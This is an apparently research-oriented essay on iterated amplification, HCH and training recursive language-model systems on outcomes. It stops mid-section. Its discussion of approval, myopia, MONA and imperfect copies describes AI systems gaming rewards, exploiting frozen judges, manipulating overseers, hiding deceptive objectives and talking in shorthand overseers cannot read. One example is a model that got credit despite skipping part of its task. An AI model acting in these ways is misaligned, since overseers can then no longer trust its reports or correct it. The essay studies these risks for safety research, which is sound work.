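# Training recursive language-model systems on outcomes: does the safety case for iterated amplification survive?

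## Background: HCH, iterated amplification and models that call themselves

A recursive language-model system answers a question by writing smaller questions, giving each one to a fresh copy of the same language model, and combining the replies. A copy can split its own question again, so one request may produce a tree of calls. Engineers build such systems today mainly because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and many short calls can cover more material than one long call. The design also has an older source in AI safety research. Between 2016 and 2018, Paul Christiano and several colleagues developed iterated amplification, a scheme for training AI on questions too big for any one person to answer or check. The idealised system at its limit is called HCH.

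### HCH

HCH is an imagined arrangement in which a person has to answer a question and can first ask a machine anything she likes. The machine gives exactly the answer she would give if she had the same machine. In effect, she is consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), named the arrangement in *Humans Consulting HCH*. The acronym stands for that title, so it contains itself, just as the definition does.

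For example, suppose a shop has received 90 letters from customers, and the manager wants to know how many complain about delivery. Reading all 90 in one sitting makes mistakes likely, so the person at the top splits the pile into three batches of 30 and asks a copy of herself the question about each batch.

```
How many of the 90 letters complain about delivery?      -> 20
|-- How many of letters 1-30 complain about delivery?    -> 7
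|-- How many of letters 31-60 complain about delivery?   -> 4
`-- How many of letters 61-90 complain about delivery?   -> 9
```

Each line of this call tree is a node. The top line is the root, and the three lines under it are its children. If 30 letters were still too many, a child could split its batch again, adding another level to the tree. The person at the root adds up three numbers without reading any letters. She knows what the numbers mean because each came from someone who understands "complain about delivery" exactly as she does.

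Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, supplies a compact notation. Amp(*M*) is the procedure in which a human *H* answers a question with access to a model *M*. HCH is then a fixed point of this operation, a machine that amplification leaves unchanged:

$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$$

A commenter under Christiano's post objected that such a process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. This happens, for example, if a person forwards every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, because any set of answers then satisfies the equation. But there is only one fixed point if every chain of delegation eventually ends with someone who answers without help, because those answers determine all the others.

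### Iterated amplification

HCH requires an unlimited number of copies of one person, so nobody can build it directly. Iterated amplification approaches it gradually, using a trained model in place of those copies and alternating between two steps. In amplification, an overseer answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. In distillation, a new model learns to produce directly the answers that the overseer and the copies of the model produced together. The new model then replaces the old one, and the two steps repeat.

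Ajeya Cotra's explainer, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program. Its neural network proposed moves, and a slow search used the network many times to find better ones. Training taught the network to predict the moves the search would choose, and the next search used the improved network. In iterated amplification, a person deciding what to delegate takes the place of the search.

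In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the loop into a training procedure. The overseer *H* receives a question, writes a sub-question, gets the current main model's answer to it, writes another sub-question, and after a fixed number of these rounds writes a final answer. A second model learns from the transcripts to predict *H*'s decisions. To save human time, this predictor takes *H*'s place on many further questions, and the main model learns from the resulting question-answer pairs. At the start the main model answers at random, so *H* gets no help and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, *H* can break slightly harder questions into easy ones, and the model learns to answer the harder ones too.

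All this requires fairly little of the person. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), she must be able to break a task into clear smaller parts and to do very small instances herself. Someone who could not secure a large computer network alone might still divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The smallest tasks are questions such as whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

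If distillation were perfect, so that each new model answered exactly as the assisted overseer would, the loop would approach HCH. Let *M*₀ be a useless starting model, and give the overseer three helpers each time. *M*₁ reproduces the person working alone. *M*₂ reproduces a person with three helpers who each work alone, which is the four-person tree for the 90 letters. *M*₃ stands for 13 people and *M*₄ for 40. Every round puts one more person on top of three copies of the previous tree, so *M*ₙ stands for (3ⁿ − 1)/2 people. (A reader's comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* does the same count with two helpers and gets 2ⁿ − 1.) *M*ₙ gives HCH's answer to any question whose tree ends within *n* levels, and more rounds widen the range of such questions.

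The argument depends heavily on the assumption of perfect distillation. Hubinger describes this as a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore the target of training, and real models fall short of it by some unknown amount. The argument is also specific to imitative amplification, in which the model copies the assisted overseer. Approval-based amplification instead rewards the model according to the assisted overseer's rating.

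The tree in the 2018 scheme exists only during training. Each iteration performs a single level of splitting, and the finished model answers without sub-calls. Christiano and colleagues expected the model's internal procedure to generally differ from the person's way of splitting, and they welcomed this because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it whole. Current systems run the tree every time a user asks something.

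### How a modern recursive program runs

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines about the simplest program of this kind. The model has two special commands, call and return. When the model writes a call containing a sub-question, the program pauses this run (the parent) and starts a new run of the same model (the child), with the sub-question as its entire prompt. When the child returns an answer, the program adds the answer to the parent's text and discards the rest of the child's text. The basic version also deletes the sub-question from the parent's text, but one variant keeps it.

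They also prove that if each call has room for *S* tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and *S* is large enough to hold the input, a recursive model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in time exponential in *S*. A model working in one unbroken text would need room exponential in *S* to do the same. The gain depends on the depth of the tree of calls. Trees with a single level of children can do no more than a model that periodically summarises its own notes, and the construction behind the full result may need an exponentially deep tree.

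The program that most later work builds on is less austere. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write Python code that does the calling. A run goes like this:

1. The program opens a Python session and stores the user's whole prompt there as a variable. It does not paste the prompt into the model's input.
2. It adds a function to the session that sends a piece of text to a model and brings back the reply.
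3. It gives the root model a short description of the stored prompt: the length, the first few characters, and how to get at the rest.
4. The root writes some code, and the session runs it. The code may cut the prompt into pieces, call the model on each piece inside a loop, and store the replies in new variables.
5. The program adds the code to the root's history, along with a shortened version of anything the code printed, and returns to step 4.
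6. Once the code sets a variable called Final, the loop stops and the program returns the value of that variable to the user.

For the letters, the root's code might be no longer than this:

```python
counts = []
for i in range(0, 90, 30):
    batch = "\n".join(letters[i:i+30])
    reply = llm_query("How many of these letters complain "
                      "about delivery? Give a number.\n" + batch)
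    counts.append(int(reply))
Final = sum(counts)
```

The tree is the same as the one the person drew, but each call receives little information. The root has the question, the size of the pile, its own code and some truncated printouts. Each sub-call has one instruction and 30 letters, and is not given the root's code, the other batches or the purpose of the count. Python puts the three replies in a list and adds them up, so the root can finish without reading any of the letters or replies. This differs from HCH, where the person who asks a sub-question reads the answer before using it.

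Another departure is that the default depth in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is one, so the sub-calls are ordinary model calls that cannot divide their task any further. At greater depths, a sub-call can get its own Python session. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the root, the sub-calls also went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so they were not strictly copies of the root model.

Human judgment about how to split a task still enters through the written instructions. These include worked examples, such as going through a book section by section while keeping notes, and suggest giving each sub-call about ten documents. Without an added warning about cost, the open model Qwen3-Coder would make thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks. Most of the experiments used models that had not been trained for the role; the exceptions were two small training runs.

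### Two ways to train the calls

Instructions can improve a model's performance only so much, so the obvious next step is to train it to split questions and answer them well. For any call in the tree, let *x* be the text the call receives and *y* the text it writes, and let π_θ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes *y* given *x*.

Imitation starts from a collection *D* of demonstrations, and it adjusts the parameters so that the demonstrated text becomes more probable:

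$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{imitation}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest, and 𝔼 stands for an average. If *D* contains the letter-counting tree above, the root learns to write three questions, each covering 30 letters, because the demonstrator did so. The formula does not depend on whether the total was correct.

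Reinforcement learning has no demonstrations. The model writes its own *y*, something scores it, and training makes the text more probable if the score *R* beat a baseline *b* and less probable if it fell short:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{reward}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Ronald Williams published the basic rule in 1992. A popular current version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, uses their average score as the baseline, and rescales by how widely the scores vary. Earlier methods trained a separate network to predict the expected score. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that training such a network is hard with language models, because trainers typically attach a reward only to the last token.

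The two formulas are similar. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes such methods in a common scheme, where they differ in the source of the texts and in the coefficient that multiplies the gradient. In imitation, the texts come from the demonstrator and the coefficient is always one, while in reinforcement learning the texts come from the model and the coefficient depends on the score.

In the shop example, suppose the right total is 20 and the model makes four attempts. One splits the pile into three batches of 30, reads them carefully and gets 20. Another searches the letters for the word "late" and happens to count 20. The other two get 17 and 23. With one point for a correct total, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and both successful attempts receive a coefficient of +0.5. If the trainer credits every call in a tree with the score of the final answer, this round reinforces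 the keyword search and the careful reading equally.

The example of the 90 letters is invented, but a model that nobody had trained on the task has done something similar. Zhang and colleagues report a run in which Qwen3-Coder had to decide which of two categories was more common among 3,182 short questions, under explicit instructions not to estimate. The model wrote a loop that classified the questions in batches of 30 and counted the labels, but the loop stopped after roughly the first 1,000. That step of the run made 382 sub-calls, far more than the batches alone required, so other code may have read more of the list. The final answer was correct, so a reward for correct answers would give the run full credit whether or not the model had read the rest.

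Christiano and colleagues proposed human decomposition for questions that have no external measure of a good answer, such as which of two transit system designs is better, where the answer depends on how a person weighs cost against usefulness. If such a measure existed, they wrote, a human would not need to propose the splits, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. Since 2025 researchers have done this with recursive models, on tasks where a program can check the final answer. The open question is which reasons for trusting the tree still hold when reward, rather than a person's example, determines which splits are kept.

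## Arguments about what makes amplification safe

The case for trusting a tree of calls rests on several claims, and training on final answers affects them differently. It helps to number them:

1. Each call does what a well-meaning person would do in its place, or what such a person would approve of.
2. Training does not favour a call's text for effects beyond the call's own answer.
3. An overseer can check the sub-questions and the answers.
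4. If every call is safe, the whole tree is safe.

In the shop example, one call counts the delivery complaints in letters 1 to 30. Premise 1 holds if the call reads the letters and reports what is in them. Under premise 2, the trainer may score the count but not what the root later does with it. Premise 3 holds if someone can tell what the sub-question means and whether 7 is the right answer. Premise 4 covers the step from three sound counts to a sound total. That step is easy when the root only has to add, and much harder when the question is which of two transit systems a city should build.

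Imitative and approval-based amplification both need all four premises, but they put the weight in different places.

| Premise | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Good conduct at each call | The person acts well, and the model copies her closely | The person's ratings favour good conduct |
| 2. No credit for later effects | Holds, because the trainer only compares the model's text with hers | Holds only if she rates an answer without waiting to see what comes of it |
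| 3. Checkable text | The score can do without it, but the person who reads the replies cannot | The score depends on it |
| 4. Safe calls make a safe tree | Must hold for a tree of people | Must hold for a tree that mixes people with models selected for high ratings |

### Approval in place of goals

Christiano developed the idea of approval-directed agents in 2014, before iterated amplification existed. A person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option after long consideration, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that look best to Hugh and pass over a winning move whose point Hugh cannot see. At each decision, the agent is limited by whichever of the two is weaker. Christiano accepted that limitation because the failures seemed milder. If Hugh is apathetic and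 rates everything superficially, Arthur does lacklustre work and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

The ratings have to reflect how much worse some mistakes are than others. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because he thinks crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. These ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour. A reward of one point for a correct final answer has the same defect, because a harmless mistake and a disastrous one both score zero.

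Arthur might also predict Hugh's ratings by ordinary goal-directed planning, in which case the danger remains inside the agent. Christiano proposed extending approval to the internal steps, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate it highly. An agent that maximises only the final rating will take an action that Hugh rates highly by mistake. If every step towards finding such an action also needs Hugh's approval, the search for it should never start. This is hard to arrange inside a neural network, but a recursive policy writes down some of its intermediate steps as sub-questions, which an overseer could rate.

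All of this is compatible with reinforcement learning. A later, more concrete version of the proposal assumes that a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm is available. The system usually acts without review, but occasionally it sends a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1. Training favours actions that would score well under review. The operator can consult as many automated assistants as she needs, all trained on the same principle, and a second learner helps her look for faults in the proposed action.

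The same idea can be used for the distillation step. A person with several helpers is slow but assumed to be trustworthy. Her judgements can define a reward function, and reinforcement learning on that reward should produce a faster, weaker agent that is also trustworthy.

Christiano even allowed for training on outcomes where direct feedback on a task is available. The operator can let the system do the task and then score the result. This is difficult when a person cannot tell whether the task succeeded, when the results take a very long time, or when doing the task gives the system a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

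The original scheme therefore differs from current training in the source of its reward. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that iterated amplification "uses no external reward function". Its training signal came from a person and her helpers, who produced or judged the answer to each question. In current training, the root reward comes from outside the tree, typically from a program that checks the final answer, and nobody judges the intermediate calls.

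Some people who think iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) will never work still defend approval. Steven Byrnes (2026) does so in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, building on a contrast drawn by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's future evaluation has a reason to manipulate her, because a manipulated person gives high marks. If she evaluates the plan beforehand, she will give "brainwash the human" a low mark because she hasn't been brainwashed yet.

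Byrnes sees two obstacles to approval-direction. An AI system may consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute has to judge them in the person's place, and it is unclear what happens where the two disagree. The person's ignorance also limits the system, which may need her approval for ideas she has never heard of. Byrnes does not believe amplification solves either problem and offers no finished alternative. Human psychology provides some evidence that approval-direction can work. Someone who takes pride in being honest will usually dislike the idea of tricking an admired friend into believing they are honest, even if the trick is sure to work. This suggests that a capable mind could be approval-directed, but leaves open how to train one.

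### Does imitation have a safer limit?

Hubinger begins his case for imitation by calling a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. No real model achieves that loss, but the definition matters because training optimizes the loss more strongly as models improve, and a measure that tracked good behaviour under weak optimization can stop tracking it under strong optimization. This kind of failure is less likely if models with the lowest possible loss are safe, although a model that hasn't reached that loss can still behave badly.

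By this standard, imitative amplification is as safe as HCH, because HCH is its optimum. Hubinger hoped that controlling what the people in the tree do would ensure that all the optimisation comes from them rather than, for instance, from ideas that spread through the tree because they are catchy. *jsd's shortform* quotes the researcher Richard Ngo expressing the same intuition: "imitation can be very powerful without being equivalently dangerous".

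Hubinger argued that the optimum of approval-based amplification is a tree of people interspersed with models trained to maximise approval, rather than a model that gives whatever answer HCH would rate most highly. This is because the rating in each round comes from a person whose helpers learned to maximise ratings in the round before. If people's approval can be gamed, as it often is in ordinary life, it can be gamed at every level of the tree. To prevent this, the person could write her own answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it comes. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because the person still reads the model's answer and it may change her mind.

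The limit of imitation is therefore better understood, but it can still be bad. A commenter noted that human society is also "a bunch of humans" and often does things that no intelligent individual would choose. William Saunders, who had compared the two versions of amplification, described one way this could happen in a tree. An input such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail corrupts one person, who then writes messages that corrupt others.

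One defence is to let each person see only very short messages. It is then unclear how they could do complex work except by acting like parts of a computer running a program that none of them understands, in which case their good intentions would protect very little. Hubinger agreed that such a restricted tree could not do much. Another objection was that safety alone is easy to achieve, since HCH is harmless if everyone is told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted this and restated the claim as being that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe.

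Saunders also raised the objection that applies most directly to today's recursive models. Imitation is more likely to be safe by default, Saunders agreed, when people can split up a problem without searching, but many problems may require a search for the answer that would win the most approval. The people in an HCH tree could carry out that search, and a model imitating them would reproduce it, along with the opportunity to game the ratings. Saunders gave decomposition itself as an example, and was unsure how imitation could find better ways of splitting questions than people already use unless it included an approval-based search.

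Training on root reward is a search of this kind, but for correctness instead of approval. A human way of splitting questions is at most the starting point for that search. Hubinger responded to Saunders's general worry by proposing that the instructions forbid dangerous searches. Saunders thought that writing such rules without crippling the system could take a lot more alignment work. He suggested that approval could be limited too, for example by having a sceptical judge quickly reject anything she does not understand.

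There was also a practical reason to prefer approval to imitation. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, reported an email exchange about why Christiano and the research organisation Ought had moved away from imitation. Christiano worried that an overseer with all her helpers would become too capable for the model to copy. A weak chess program that imitates a grandmaster as closely as possible may start a deep combination and be unable to finish it. It would do better to choose simpler moves, and a rating can teach it to do so. Dai suggested that the overseer could instead lower her level as a teacher does, by raising the difficulty gradually and backing off when the model stops learning.

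### Does short-sighted training protect anything?

Researchers discuss premise 2 as "myopia". Myopic reinforcement learning scores each action when the agent takes it and assigns it no credit for later events. Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has large drawbacks and adds little safety.

The drawback is that the supervisor has to do the forecasting. The reward for the Go program AlphaGo could be a simple rule for who had won. To score each move on its merits, people would have had to understand moves at AlphaGo's level of play. Ngo thought this would have delayed the program by years or decades.

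Ngo's argument that myopia buys little safety starts from an equivalence. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the supervisor's score for action *a* in situation *s*, let *s*′ be the situation that follows, and let γ be the weight that a far-sighted agent gives to the next step. Now define an ordinary reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

A far-sighted agent values an action at its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next. With this *R*, the added term cancels the subtracted one, so the value of each action is exactly *M*(*s*, *a*). The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both kinds of training, and if making long-term plans would help the far-sighted agent do well, it would also help the myopic agent.

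Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument proves too much. If *M* is filled with random numbers, the formula still gives a reward that the resulting behaviour maximises, although nobody expects random behaviour to gather power. The equivalence is mathematically correct, but the safety of approval depends on how a supervisor arrives at her scores, which the equivalence does not cover.

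Ngo also considered an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to work out where the story is going. She foresees the propaganda in enough detail for it to influence her, so she gives the opening a higher score. If her forecasts were too vague for that to happen, Ngo argued, they would also be too vague to train an agent for demanding work such as building a rocket, where the value of a particular bolt may only become clear months later.

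Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, gave the main defence. He argued that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic strategy score highest, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to, because the person would have to approve of the steps leading to the catastrophe. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went around in circles because its automated reward favoured this. A person rating its actions would not have approved.

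Shah also assumed that the overseer is more capable than the agent, as amplification is supposed to ensure, and can therefore recognise a good action without waiting for the result. The two largely agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah conceded that an overseer weaker than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences.

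In the same exchange, Ngo considered a compromise in which the overseer rates each action separately, but only after the run ends. If the early actions have misled her about the result, she will approve of all of them, which has the same effect as passing a reward back from the end of the run. Node reward in a call tree has this weakness whenever the overseer rates a sub-answer after seeing the final answer. It protects premise 2 only if she judges the sub-answer on its own terms or by her own forecast of its consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later turned the forecast approach into a training method.

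Hubinger pointed out that imitation avoids the problem of a misled overseer. The overseer writes the best answer she can, and an automatic comparison measures how far the model's answer is from hers. She never judges the consequences of the model's answer, so the model has no judgement to influence. Ngo thought this reasonable but did not expect imitation to keep up with other methods.

Shah, Ngo and Demski also agreed that a myopic training process is unlikely to guarantee a model that thinks myopically. Hubinger gives an example that could arise even under imitation. A model that is optimizing for later effects might make its answers simpler, and therefore less useful, so that their reader becomes easier to predict. Hubinger planned to inspect the model for myopia directly, with tools that could reveal how it chooses its outputs.

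Demski proposed judging a training scheme by whether small errors in the score can cause large errors in the outcome. For a model that imitates HCH, unrelated errors in separate answers would be tolerable, but not errors that propagate up the tree, such as a wrong conclusion about human values that many other calls rely on.

### Imperfect copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, thinks errors of this sort would be fatal. He said so in the comments on Hubinger's LessWrong post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). Another commenter, Edouard Harris, had restated the case for imitation with an example in which people train a model to behave like a smart and trustworthy man called Bob, run it at a million times his speed, and ask it how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky answered that accurate copies of Bob will arrive many years too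 late, and that the imperfect copies people can make sooner will kill everyone if they scale up to vast amounts of work.

Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitative amplification. A model that behaves like Bob during training may have some other objective that happens to produce the same behaviour, and amplifying such a model is not safe. He went on to defend a narrower proposal, which was to find a kind of agent whose only aim is to produce the output that HCH would produce, with no goals about how that output affects the world.

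How much error a tree can tolerate depends on how the errors combine. If each call independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, then a tree of 40 calls, the size that *M*₄ stands for, has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, chance of containing at least one. In the 3,280-call tree of *M*₈, at least one is practically certain. Extra calls that check the work can catch many independent errors, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so checking by another copy helps less than it would if errors were independent. Premise 4 therefore needs more than calls that are usually fine. This doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is a forecast and comes with no threshold for how good a copy would have to be.

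Yudkowsky also doubted that short-sighted parts could make a safe whole. He argued that if a system produces a working design for a machine whose effects unfold over days, something in the system has reasoned about those effects, whatever the individual parts do. John Wentworth suggested that Yudkowsky would probably respond to the idea of imitating HCH by saying that the far-sighted reasoning has moved into HCH, which must then be either dangerous or too weak. The commenter dxu added that a model good enough to copy a process's useful planning would also copy any tendency to deceive. Hubinger replied in the evhub thread that the solution is to choose a process that does not deceive. On this account, the only reason to imitate HCH instead of running it directly is that running it would take far too many resources.

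Wentworth also argued, more favourably, that an AI system imitating humans who work on alignment is at least as likely to succeed as those humans, provided it does the kind of work they would do and imitates them correctly. HCH departs from the first condition because people do not normally do research as a tree of copies, and flawed training departs from the second.

### Supervising process or outcomes

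Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes a related argument that does not depend on HCH. People can come to trust a system by its results or by understanding why each part does its job. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well, though they could not have tested the whole procedure many times. A literature review on iron supplements can work the same way. The reviewer lists candidate papers, checks whether each is a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the reader, and drops those that fail. Each step makes sense by itself, so people can demonstrate it or give feedback on it. Splitting up the task is another step of this kind.

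Ought claimed that this approach works on questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over decades, and that it gives the AI system no outcome measure to game.

Ought's example of the alternative is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. One of its networks looks like a model of the game because it takes a state and a move and produces the next state. But training adjusts all the networks together to maximise reward, so the "states" need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Ought expected the same problem with any sensible decomposition, because tuning the whole system on one overall score "messes with the meaning of the components". OpenAI's WebGPT, which searches the web before answering, was an intermediate case because it kept the separate steps but learned whatever search queries led to highly rated final answers. Training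 a recursive policy on root reward goes further by also changing the replies to its queries.

The comparison with MuZero may be too pessimistic. MuZero's internal states were numbers that never had an agreed meaning, but the calls in a tree exchange sentences. Those sentences had an agreed meaning before training began, so they could lose it slowly or only in part.

Ought also admitted that engineers can almost always improve a chosen metric by training end to end, which creates pressure to do so. It hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist this pressure by having one part reject any change that blurred the roles of the others. A commenter asked why the system's owners would want such a rule when they face the same pressure. The commenter thought reuse was a better protection, because many robots can share one general vision module, which gives its makers a reason to keep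 the interface clear. Reuse does little to protect recursive policies, since the same model writes both sides of every exchange and nobody else has to read it.

A different commenter questioned whether process is easier to trust than outcomes. They argued that thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a network trained for a known outcome, so people's limited attention might be better used to describe the outcome well. The objection has some force for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but much less for the long-range questions that Ought had in mind. Ought also thought that mostly process-based systems with a little training on outcomes would probably be fine.

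### What root reward removes

Root reward removes premise 2 by construction, because a sub-call's credit depends only on what the rest of the tree does with its answer. Suppose one child in the shop example misses a complaint and reports 8 instead of 9, while another reports 5 instead of 4. The total is still 20, so root reward credits both children. Training then favours a miscount because it cancels another one, whereas an overseer who checked either batch would have marked the miscount down. The root's final answer is the exception, because it is scored directly.

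Training can select a call for its later effects without the call pursuing those effects. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes this distinction by reserving the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. Root reward is not guaranteed to produce such an agent, but one can no longer argue that training never pushed in that direction.

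Imitation and approval support premise 1 by tying each call to a person. Root reward puts the premise in doubt because it doesn't refer to any person. The premise may still be true in practice, since these models have learned from human writing and often start with instructions on how to delegate. Human habits of splitting questions can survive training if they also lead to correct answers.

Premise 3 is in a similar position. Root reward neither penalises nor favours clear sub-questions, and two copies of the same model may be able to communicate in a shorthand that people cannot follow.

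Premise 4 is about what follows if every call is safe, so root reward cannot refute it. But the arguments for it were about trees of people, and outcome training adjusts both what each call does and how the calls fit together. It could settle on combinations of calls that each look harmless but are harmful together. Root reward also has an advantage over imitation, which scores each call separately and so misses errors that build up across the tree. Root reward penalises any tree whose errors spoil the final answer. This helps only where someone can check that answer, and Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for questions where nobody can.

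## What each training signal selects for: the mathematics

Root reward is only one way to score a tree of calls, and the choice of score determines which of a model's habits training strengthens. The main schemes differ in the kind of signal they use, who gives it, and whether it covers one call or the whole tree. The signal can be an example of what to write, a judgment of the model's text made before its results are known, or a score based on those results.

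Each source of training signal has its own weakness. Clever text can persuade a human judge to accept a wrong answer. A fixed model's blind spots stay the same throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit them. If the policy judges its own work, the judge changes with every update. Persuasive wording has no effect on a program that checks answers, but the program checks only what its author thought to include.

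Recent methods answer the three questions differently. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO; Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores each call on its own sub-task, using a checking program where one exists and a fixed language model otherwise. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the job, without waiting to see what happens. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy as its own judge. Before a child starts work, its parent writes a list of weighted success criteria, and afterwards a separate run of the same model scores the child against that list. Yang and colleagues trained recursive models to imitate demonstrations from puzzle-solving programs instead of people.

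| Scheme | Kind of signal | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Demonstration | A person with helpers | One answer |
| Solver traces (Yang and colleagues) | Demonstration | A puzzle-solving program | One call |
| Approval-based amplification | Judgement in advance, if she rates without waiting | A person with helpers | One answer |
| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | Judgement in advance, plus any immediate reward | A person, a written rule or a fixed model | One step |
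| RAO (Gandhi and colleagues) | Result afterwards | A program or a fixed model | One call, with an optional bonus for its children |
| Self-evaluation of a child's work (Lyu and colleagues) | Result afterwards, on criteria fixed in advance | The policy itself | One call |
| Root reward | Result afterwards | Usually a program | The whole tree |

### How credit spreads through a tree

For a call *v* in a tree *T*, let *x*ᵥ be everything the call has in view, including its children's replies, and let *y*ᵥ be the text it writes. The program that carries messages between calls has no trainable parameters. The log-probability of the tree is therefore the sum of log π_θ(*y*ᵥ | *x*ᵥ) over all its calls, plus terms that training cannot change. Root reward gives the tree a single score *R*(*T*), and the reinforcement learning formula becomes

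$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{root}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(T)-b)\sum_{v\in T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_v\mid x_v)\Big]$$

Every call has the same coefficient, the root's score minus the baseline. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this problem in long runs of a single agent, where one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. A tree applies the same coefficient to many calls that had no access to each other's work.

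Over many runs the bluntness averages out, but what remains is still not a reward for accuracy. Take one child *c*, hold its question and its answer fixed, and average over everything else in the tree. The coefficient on its text becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)\mid x_c,y_c]-b$$

If a correct final answer earns one point, the first term is the probability that the root answers correctly given what this child wrote. The accuracy of the child's answer matters only if it changes that probability, and a more accurate answer can lower it.

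The cancelling miscounts from the shop example show when this happens. Suppose the call for the last batch reports 8 instead of 9 three times out of four, while the call for the middle batch reports the correct 4 half the time and 5 otherwise. The total is right 25% of the time when the middle call is correct, and 75% of the time when it reports 5, because its error usually cancels the last call's. The baseline is 0.5, so the correct middle count gets an average coefficient of −0.25 and the wrong one gets +0.25. If the last call made its mistake only one time in four, the signs would reverse. Root reward strengthens whichever combination of habits already works more often, which need not be accuracy in every call.

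Random errors will not line up like this across thousands of different piles of letters, but systematic errors can. For example, if the children tend to overcount, the root may learn to reduce the total to compensate, and a child that counts correctly would then make the final answer wrong.

Node reward gives each call its own score *s*ᵥ:

$$g_{\text{node}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v\in T}(s_v-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_v\mid x_v)\Big]$$

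Now the middle call gets +0.5 for reporting 4 and −0.5 for reporting 5, whatever the last call does. Gandhi and colleagues take the baseline from the root scores of other trees generated from the same question. They prove that this does not bias the update, because those trees are independent of the text being scored. A child that counts correctly inside a failed tree can therefore still get a positive coefficient.

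This removes the reason to compensate for a sibling, but the score still applies to everything the call wrote in reaching its answer. A keyword search that happens to find 4 matches gets the same +0.5 as a careful reading. All calls share one set of parameters, so a shortcut rewarded in one place can also become more common elsewhere in the tree.

Yang and colleagues measured how often models give correct answers with invalid work, using a task where an exact solver could check every step. Small models had to say whether the player to move could force a win on a 4×4 Go board. A model that reasoned in one continuous text gave the right verdict on 96.9% of positions, but only 81.6% came with a search that was valid when replayed. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Both models had learned by imitation, so reward did not cause the gap between right verdicts and valid searches.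 But a reward for right verdicts could have reinforced the invalid searches that accompanied them.

A parent's score also covers the sub-questions it writes. If an odd phrasing gets more useful replies from its children, the parent's own success reinforces that phrasing. Node reward therefore selects splits by their results, as root reward does, but over a narrower range of results.

To avoid this, someone has to score the sub-question before the reply comes back. MONA trains agents this way. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent has a "control incentive" over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent this incentive over the current state, the current reward and all later states and rewards, while MONA limits it to the current state, reward and approval. The agent can still earn a high mark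 by writing a sub-question that persuades the overseer. The approval also has to be a real forecast. When the researchers instead let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval, the trained model learned to exploit the frozen one.

### An older version of the same choice

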